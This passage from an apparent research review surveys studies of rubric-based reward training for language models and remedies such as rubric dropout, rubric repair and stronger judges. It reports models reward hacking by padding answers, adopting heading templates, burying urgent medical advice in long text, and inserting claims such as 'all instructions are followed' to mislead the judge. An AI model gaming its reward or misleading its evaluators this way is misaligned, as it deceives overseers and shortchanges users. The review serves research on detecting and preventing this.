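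Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), sampling 16 answers per question. Their best version outperformed a model trained on a single score from a judge without a rubric. It did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions.

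In that best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, which replaced the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle". A generic rubric that applied the same criteria to every answer, such as concision and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each question. This fits Popham's complaint that very general criteria teach nobody anything.

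GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's leniency. The science result is more reliable because padding a response can't make a wrong choice correct.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to everyday requests. They turned each instruction into a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions. In one example, the instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, a judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

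Viswanathan and colleagues' model improved on all five benchmarks they tried, whereas every other kind of automatic feedback produced mixed results. On FollowBench, which tests whether a model obeys several constraints at once, it met all the constraints on 75.3 percent of requests, up from 71.4 percent. But their training method was gentler than GRPO. They sampled two answers to each instruction from the original model, kept the pairs that differed most, and trained the model to prefer the better answer. The model therefore could not keep producing new answers that exploited the judge. Even so, in early trials it sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a criterion to every checklist to discourage this.

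### Judges' mistakes and gaps in the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how training on rubric rewards fails, and it shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*. Reward hacking means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In the medical training, the model went through about 12,500 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question every time, about a million answers in total.

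Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but had no effect on the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had just begun to meet, according to the training judge, and calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected.

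| Training judge | New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | New credit that the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the credit the policy gained late in training was undeserved in the panel's view. The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a criterion that had several parts, crediting a point that the answer only implied, and accepting something on the right topic that wasn't the required claim. Crediting "some medicines can interact" in the padded answer was a mistake of the last kind. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

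On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 31.6 percent by the end. Both finished well above their starting scores, but HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, so it may share some of the training rubrics' gaps.

To look for gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained under the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

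| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

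The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The policy met 26 percent of the criteria for these disclaimers at the start of training and 60 percent at the end. A disclaimer is the closest medical equivalent of a memorised conclusion, because a model can attach the same sentence to almost any answer. But the figures don't show how often the advice was out of place, and sometimes a patient should see a doctor.

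The judges who worked without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and asked them to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Those instructions are sensible, but they disfavor the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. A judge told only to pick the more useful answer might have chosen the policy's answers more often.

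The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A likely reason is that its answers to those questions grew less, to about 3,400 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench with its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 percent of their weight to avoiding faults. Those rubrics can't explain these ratings, though, because the policy hadn't trained on them and the judges weren't using them.

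### A score that peaked while the reward kept rising

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked their models every 20 training steps, which can show when a model went wrong, unlike a comparison of only its first and last versions. They were testing a remedy, but they also trained models without it. The largest of these had 8 billion parameters and was trained on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each check, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions that it had not trained on.

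Both scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2 percent between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. By then, the policy was earning 98 percent of the available reward on the training questions. If the training judge had been equally lenient throughout, its scores would have been too high but would still have risen and fallen with the reference judge's.

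The medical decline of three points is modest, especially as the peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. When Yang and colleagues ran one of their other set-ups twice, the results differed by about three points through chance alone. The science result is harder to dismiss because the reference score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent. Smaller models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, also declined in both subjects.

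This study also has the clearest sign of a template. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every answer reached the length limit. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next words, was also low, meaning the text was more predictable. It averaged 0.295 in science, compared with 0.347 in a run with the remedy.

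Yang and colleagues describe the template but don't count how many answers used it. Their entropy comparison also doesn't show how varied the model's answers were before training. Low entropy could also mean that the model had learned to assign more probability to the right answers, although the falling reference score makes that unlikely here.

Some of the rubrics nearly require a template. One question asks for the probability that a die roll is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is one half, yet the rubric requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. Another question asks only for the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. Its 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two of the criteria call for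 a brief, focused answer, which is hard to reconcile with the rest.

Andrade's rubric, which required five paragraphs for a story about a trip, had the same fault. A pupil knows that the requirement applies only to that assignment, but rewarding a language model for headings on thousands of questions encourages it to use them on the next one as well.

### What falls while the total rises

Even when a rubric asks for brevity, a model may get more reward by ignoring the request. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general chat and sorted the rubric criteria into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total reward kept rising, but the score for communication style levelled off, and within that group the score for conciseness fell steadily.

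When Xia and colleagues traced the fall to individual answers, they found that the policy was listing irrelevant or repetitive material to meet more criteria. This differs from the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, because here the rubrics did mention conciseness, but the other criteria outweighed it. A policy that lost one point for rambling but earned three for the facts it happened to mention would still raise its total score.

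Xia and colleagues also report falls in factual reliability and communication style after a statistical adjustment, which removes the part of each group's score that can be predicted from the scores of the groups before it. A fall in what remains means that factual reliability lagged behind the other groups, which is less alarming than a fall in reliability itself. The drop in conciseness doesn't depend on this adjustment, and is confirmed by the length of the answers, which grew by about 38 percent on average between step 400 and step 600.

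On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to demanding requests, the policy's score rose from 61.8 percent to a peak of 70.8 percent. It averaged 67.4 percent late in training, keeping about two-thirds of the improvement.

Several of the early gains were clearly real. Xia and colleagues' science model improved from 36.4 percent to an average of 40.7 percent late in training on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where headings and disclaimers can't raise the score. The rubric had taught the model more than padding, though a critic who looked only at the final answers might miss this, much as critics of the five-paragraph essay sometimes overlook the pupils whose writing had no structure before.

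### Worse in medicine, better in writing

The harm seems to depend heavily on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task, with three separate runs for each to reduce the effect of chance. In medicine, the smaller model met more of HealthBench's detailed criteria after training, rising from 26.6 to 32.1 percent. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

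In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call the emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. Most of the information may have been correct, but a frightened parent needs to see the urgent advice first.

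Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they reworded an answer. A model could therefore leave out the most important advice, name one more relevant item and still earn a higher reward.

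They then showed pairs of answers to two judges from different companies, without any rubric. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on rubrics. This seriously weakens any argument from medicine that rubric rewards ruin prose. Perhaps length does less harm in writing tasks, since a story or a report can be long without hiding an urgent decision. The judges may also have preferred the trained model because the untrained one was a weak writer.

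In the science row, one judge preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair, while the other preferred the untrained model in nine pairs out of ten. At least one of them must be a poor guide to what a scientist would want, which is a reason to be cautious about all these results. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as human experts tend to agree with each other. But that check covered single criteria, so it doesn't establish that the panel's overall preference between a long answer and a short one matches a patient's or a doctor's.

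Evidence on creative writing is still thin and conflicting. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the smaller model's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 27.9 to 35.0. A model trained only to imitate sample answers from the training data reached 35.5, so the improvement did not require the rubric reward. *RISE-RL* (2026), which starts from the same 4-billion-parameter model, reports that ordinary rubric training made creative writing less coherent and weakened its style. Its own method improved coherence and style, and increased the variety among six answers to the same prompt by 5.8 percent.

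Variety among answers to one prompt is useful to measure, but a formula would show up mainly across prompts. A model could write six different stories about a lighthouse and still end every story, on any subject, with a character learning a lesson. To detect that, researchers would have to compare the structure of answers to many prompts, as the Brooklyn College readers did when they noticed the same three linking words in a whole batch of essays.

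### Larger models and shared rubrics

A model's size made little difference to how much it exploited a weak judge, at least up to 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment, with the weak judge, on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters to test whether small models fall into templates because they can't do any better. The larger models earned higher scores from the reference judges. But the share of new credit that the panel rejected started near 39 percent in the original model and both larger ones, and rose by about 25 percentage points in each.

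Nobody in these studies trained a model as capable as the reference judges. A stronger model might meet the hard criteria by giving the correct dose and drug interaction, but it might also be better at exploiting a judge's oversights. A result from the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that missing knowledge isn't always the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric into the untrained model's instructions, the reference judges gave its answers 0.75 out of 1. The policy trained under the weak judge, which answered without seeing the rubric, never scored above 0.38. The model could produce most of the required content when its instructions specified what to include.

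The experiments are also less independent than they look, because Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Xia and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all took most or all of their rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. If RubricHub's criteria reward headings and lists unusually often, all four would find similar habits. Most of the set-ups had only one training run. The agreement between the four is good evidence about RubricHub, but weaker evidence about rubrics that a careful expert would write.

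### Other causes of uniform style

People who read a lot of AI-generated text often complain that it all sounds alike. Rubrics are not necessarily the cause, since models can become uniform without them. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that training methods which maximise a single score, including GRPO and the pairwise method used for the checklists, themselves reduce the variety of a model's answers. It also cites research in which models trained on human preferences were less varied than people, or than models that had only learned to follow instructions.

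GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average, and the reward itself does not encourage the model to keep using several good approaches. If one structure scores higher slightly more often than another, repeated updates can make it the usual choice even when the judge is perfect. A model might therefore open every answer the same way because that opening is good, because the judge overrates it, or because it happened to score well early in training.

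In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy would learn to exploit a preference they had planted in the judge. Answers earned a bonus for one of four features unrelated to quality, which were particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise and a set format. The researchers tried each feature on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the preference, starting between steps 68 and 478, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

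In the other two, the policy apparently produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn from it. It also tended to learn a feature sooner if its good answers already contained it. Headings appear in many good answers, so they would be easy to learn.

These experiments show that a judge's preference can cause stock wording. But the bonus was half of the highest possible reward, so the experiments don't show how much a judge's ordinary quirks would affect wording. Models trained on the instruction-following tasks with a planted preference for certain words, self-praise or a format also wrote less well. They scored 3.9 to 4.0 on WritingBench, a general writing test, compared with 4.4 for a model trained without a planted preference.

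Other comparisons also suggest that the reward matters, not just the algorithm. Yang and colleagues' policy kept more variety when they changed only which criteria counted at each step. When Xia and colleagues replaced the rubric with a reward model trained on preferences, their policy averaged 77.1 percent on Arena-Hard late in training, compared with 67.4 percent with the rubric. Arena-Hard measures a judge's preferences, so the preference reward had an advantage there. The higher score doesn't show whether the writing was less uniform.

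To separate these causes, someone could train three copies of one model on the same prompts, one with a rubric reward, one with a single overall score and one with a preference reward, then count how often each copy reuses the same structure on unrelated subjects. If all three ended up using headings and lists, the rubric would be a poor explanation for the template.

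## Can rubric rewards be changed to prevent templated answers?

Several changes to the reward slow the decline, but nobody has shown that any of them stops it. Researchers have changed which criteria count at each training step, what the rubric contains, how a program combines the scores, and which model judges the answers. Most measured only answer quality, so it is often unclear whether a remedy made the answers less alike or just better.

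### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout, and the models they trained without it fell into using headings and placeholder lists. At every training step, a program leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It draws a different selection the next time the model gets that question. A habit such as opening with a bulleted summary therefore earns its points only when the selection includes a criterion about organisation. The training judge still marks the whole rubric at once, so dropout requires no extra judging.

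All the answers to a question have to be scored on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO rewards an answer for scoring higher than the others in its group. In the painkiller example from the previous section, the strict judge gives the short answer 0.7 and the padded answer 0.4 on the full rubric. If each answer had its own selection, the padded answer might be scored on organisation, clarity and the advice to see a clinician, all of which it meets, and get 1.0. The short answer might be scored on organisation, the advice to see a clinician and the dose, and get 0.5. Training would then favour padding by chance. A shared selection can also favour the wrong answer, but both answers are then judged on the same criteria.

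Dropout doesn't make a template less profitable on average. Suppose each criterion drops out with probability *f*. An answer's lead over its group then shrinks, on average, to (1 − *f*) of its former size, however the answer earned it, and GRPO's standardisation removes that shrinkage. Only the steadiness of the lead changes:

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) × (*w*₁²*d*₁² + … + *w*ₖ²*d*ₖ²)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight and *d* is the answer's verdict on that criterion minus the group's average verdict. An answer can lead by 6 points because of one heavy criterion or six equally weighted light ones. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 3. But the lead from the heavy criterion is always either 6 or 0, while the lead from the light ones falls between 2 and 4 nearly four times in five. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that exploits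 a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If they are right, dropout should protect less well against a template that meets many criteria at once.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicates, because any copy that remains still rewards much the same content. The rubric on nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about the upper age limit: the response must say that the injury is uncommon after age 5, say that its incidence falls sharply around then, and include this in a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If each criterion has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5 percent of the time. Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria in advance and drops each group as a unit, so all three disappear 50 percent of the time.

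The table shows the reference judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters) under ordinary dropout. ResearchQA tests long answers to scholarly questions.

| Reference judge's score | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, best | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard, late average | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, best | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
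| ResearchQA, late average | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Criterion dropout raised the average ResearchQA score late in training by up to 7 points. The gains were largest on demanding criteria. By step 600, the model met 55.9 percent of the criteria asking for a comparison when half the criteria were dropped during training, compared with 41.9 percent without dropout. For criteria asking for an example, the gain was only about 4 points.

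Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. Between its peak and step 600, the ResearchQA score fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30 percent dropped and 16.4 points with 50 percent dropped. All three runs peaked near step 200. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at that point would have had a far better model than either dropout run had produced by step 600.

The medical gains are less certain. The largest was 3 points on HealthBench-Hard, where a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. When Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run, the model averaged only 23.1, so the whole gain could be due to chance. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six of their comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker repeat run, and the better of the two ordinary dropout runs scored higher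 than both Block Dropout runs.

Xia and colleagues provide more reassuring evidence for ordinary dropout, because they had no reason to favor it. They compared it with their own method and still found late gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test.

Dropping too many criteria may do harm. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, every dropout share from 20 to 50 percent gave slightly better results than no dropout, while 60 percent gave results half a point worse. They suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. That is plausible, but a half-point difference could easily be chance.

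A method called POW3R takes nearly the opposite approach. It keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those on which the answers in a group differ most, since they give the policy the most information about which answer is better. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, POW3R averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for training without a defense, and it scored lower at every matched checkpoint. They suspect that it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. Their version left out two features of the original, including one that smooths the weights over time, so the result may not apply to POW3R as designed.

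### Rewriting the rubric

If a rubric rewards headings and doesn't penalize padding, an obvious remedy is to add a penalty. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) report that a model they were training at Meta to follow complicated instructions began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other required a complete last sentence.

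He and colleagues report that this solved the problem in their experiments, and they illustrate it with a request for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the model explained after each joke which requirements it met, then printed the whole set several more times. With them, it wrote only the five jokes. In both versions, though, three of the five jokes begin "Why did the number". The new criteria removed the self-praise but not the joke formula. Florida's list of discouraged devices had the same limit, because officials could list only the tricks they had noticed.

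Other researchers add criteria during training, as new habits appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare pairs of answers to the same question, one from the current version of the model being trained and the other from either the original model or the version one step earlier. The comparing model looked for differences that the rubric missed and turned them into new criteria, about eight per question. One new criterion rewarded answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

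They tested the results on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with a standard answer. The scores in the right-hand column are adjusted for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus one fixed list of criteria for every question | 44.4% | 30.3% |
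| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Ordinary rubric training raised the win rate by 16 points, but the entire gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The new criteria added as much as 8.6 points before the adjustment but only 2.4 to 3.5 after it. The fixed list, which Rezaei and colleagues present as the weaker approach, did almost as well as their method after the adjustment. Their method improved the answers, but much of its apparent advantage on this benchmark seems to come from length.

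In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. For each question, another model reads all the sampled answers and writes positive criteria for strengths the rubric missed and negative criteria for shared faults. One such fault was copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look precise. A program then deletes any added criterion on which every answer got the same score, and keeps those whose scores vary most between answers.

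The average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it, about level with OpenAI's commercial research system. This gain doesn't show how much the changing rubric contributed, because it also includes the effects of reinforcement learning itself and of separate rewards for formatting, searching and citing. Like POW3R, the program favours the criteria that separate answers most, but many of those criteria are new, so the policy has had less time to learn how to exploit them.

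A penalty for templated answers may do nothing if it is added too late. Once every sampled answer to a question uses the same five headings, a criterion that penalises those headings gives every answer the same mark, and Shao and colleagues' program would delete it. The penalty has to be added while some answers still lack the headings. The model that writes the criteria also works on one question at a time, so it may miss a habit that appears across many questions. Shan and Shao add that when a rubric and a policy change together, each can reinforce the other's errors, and the meaning of the criteria can drift.

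Developers can also search for gaps before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout, do this with several language models:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. A second model confirms that the fault is there and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
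4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for up to seven rounds. It nearly automates Grant Wiggins's rule about criteria that bad work can meet. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

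The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. They were hardly any longer than the unrepaired rubrics. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, accuracy dropped to 71.7 percent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics from several methods, and their repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. With one of the models, the best competing method had a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate (40.0 percent against 39.6), but the repaired rubrics led by 33.6 percent to 31.9 after the adjustment for length. They also led on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style. This is indirect evidence that they encouraged less padding and formatting. But the attacker looks for serious faults, so it may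 not flag unnecessary headings in a correct answer.

### Combining the scores differently

Xia and colleagues found that conciseness fell because other criteria outweighed it. To remedy this, they compare answers separately on each group of criteria, such as factual reliability or communication style. They standardise the answers' scores within each group, as GRPO normally does with the total score, and then average the groups with equal weight.

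Suppose a rubric gives facts 80 percent of the weight, and style and safety 10 percent each. A rambling answer scores 0.8 on facts, 0.2 on style and 0.5 on safety, and a concise one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Under the ordinary reward, which is the weighted sum of these scores, the rambling answer gets 0.71 and the concise one 0.70. If the answers are instead compared separately on facts, style and safety, the concise answer ranks higher because it wins on style and safety and loses only on facts.

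The example also shows a danger. Facts now count no more than style, although the rubric gave them eight times the weight, and with only two answers a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. A developer of medical models might not want that. In Xia and colleagues' tests, though, the method did at least as well as dropout on all four benchmarks. These are averages from late in training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary rubric reward | Better dropout run | Competition within groups |
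|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The advantage over dropout was smallest in medicine, where the rubrics' weight was already spread most evenly. When Xia and colleagues skipped the standardising step and averaged the groups' raw scores, the model did worse on Arena-Hard than with the ordinary reward, because groups with widely spread scores dominated the average.

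Competition within groups also made the answers about 13 percent shorter at step 600 than they were under the ordinary reward. But the answers were still getting longer at nearly the same rate. They were shorter at step 400 and had grown by 37 percent since then, compared with 38 percent under the ordinary reward.

Balancing the groups can't help with qualities that no criterion mentions. For those, Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on people's preferences between whole answers. Before adding its score, they subtracted the part that the rubric scores could predict, so that it mainly contributed what the rubric had missed. This seems consistent with Thomas Newkirk's argument that readers respond to a paper as a whole before they fill in the categories.

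This combination averaged 79.6 percent on Arena-Hard late in training, only 2.5 points more than the preference model alone. Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because preference models tend to reward length and formatting, so the combination could bring back the habits it is meant to prevent. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only on general chat.

A stricter option is to reward an answer only if it meets every criterion. The model then cannot make up for a missing fact with easy points for layout. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained this way met every criterion on 58.1 percent of test requests, compared with 53.6 percent when it was trained on the share of criteria met. This comparison favoured the stricter reward, because the test also counted only answers that met every criterion.

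An all-or-nothing reward, which gives credit only to answers that meet every criterion, would be hard to use with long rubrics. If a model has a 90 percent chance of meeting each criterion independently, it meets all the criteria in a seven-item rubric about 48 percent of the time, but in a 30-item rubric only about 4 percent. With the longer rubric, every answer in most groups would get zero, so GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. An answer would also still need headings to earn the reward if one of the criteria required them.

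### Using a better judge

A stronger judge removes much of the undeserved credit, but it can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges rate overall quality without the rubric, ratings fell by 2.3 points out of 7 in medicine and 1.7 in science for models trained with the weak judge. For models trained with the stronger judge, they fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science. Even in science, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6 percent of its comparisons with the original model.

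Developers use weak judges partly because they cost less. The reference judge that Yang and colleagues used costs about 20 times as much as their training judge. Another team, He and colleagues, instead trained their own judge on experts' verdicts. Training raised its agreement with experts from 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, which matched a strong commercial model.

In one example, the user asked for an invitation to a child's dragon party and allowed five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the untrained judge rewrote the invitation over and over while trying to count the exclamation marks. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation, but it used ten exclamation marks.

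Stopping training early may be the simplest protection, but the training judge's scores keep rising, so they can't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the reference judges' highest score. Although the signal can show when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

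### Which studies looked for templates

Only Yang and colleagues measured the variety of the text directly. The others measured quality or, at most, length and style:

| Study | Evidence about the answers |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Quality scores, entropy and a description of late answers |
| Xia and colleagues | Quality scores, length and marks for conciseness |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Quality ratings, length and number of factual claims |
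| Rezaei and colleagues | Quality scores, some adjusted for length |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Quality scores, some adjusted for length or style |
| He and colleagues | Quality scores and a few sample answers |
| Shao and colleagues | Quality scores, including scores for citations |

In science, entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with ordinary dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. In medicine the order was the same but the differences were smaller. Yang and colleagues also report that the answers from the dropout runs did not settle on a single template. These results are the best evidence that any remedy makes answers less formulaic, but entropy doesn't measure how an answer is organised. A model could raise its entropy by varying its sentences while still putting the same five headings on every answer.
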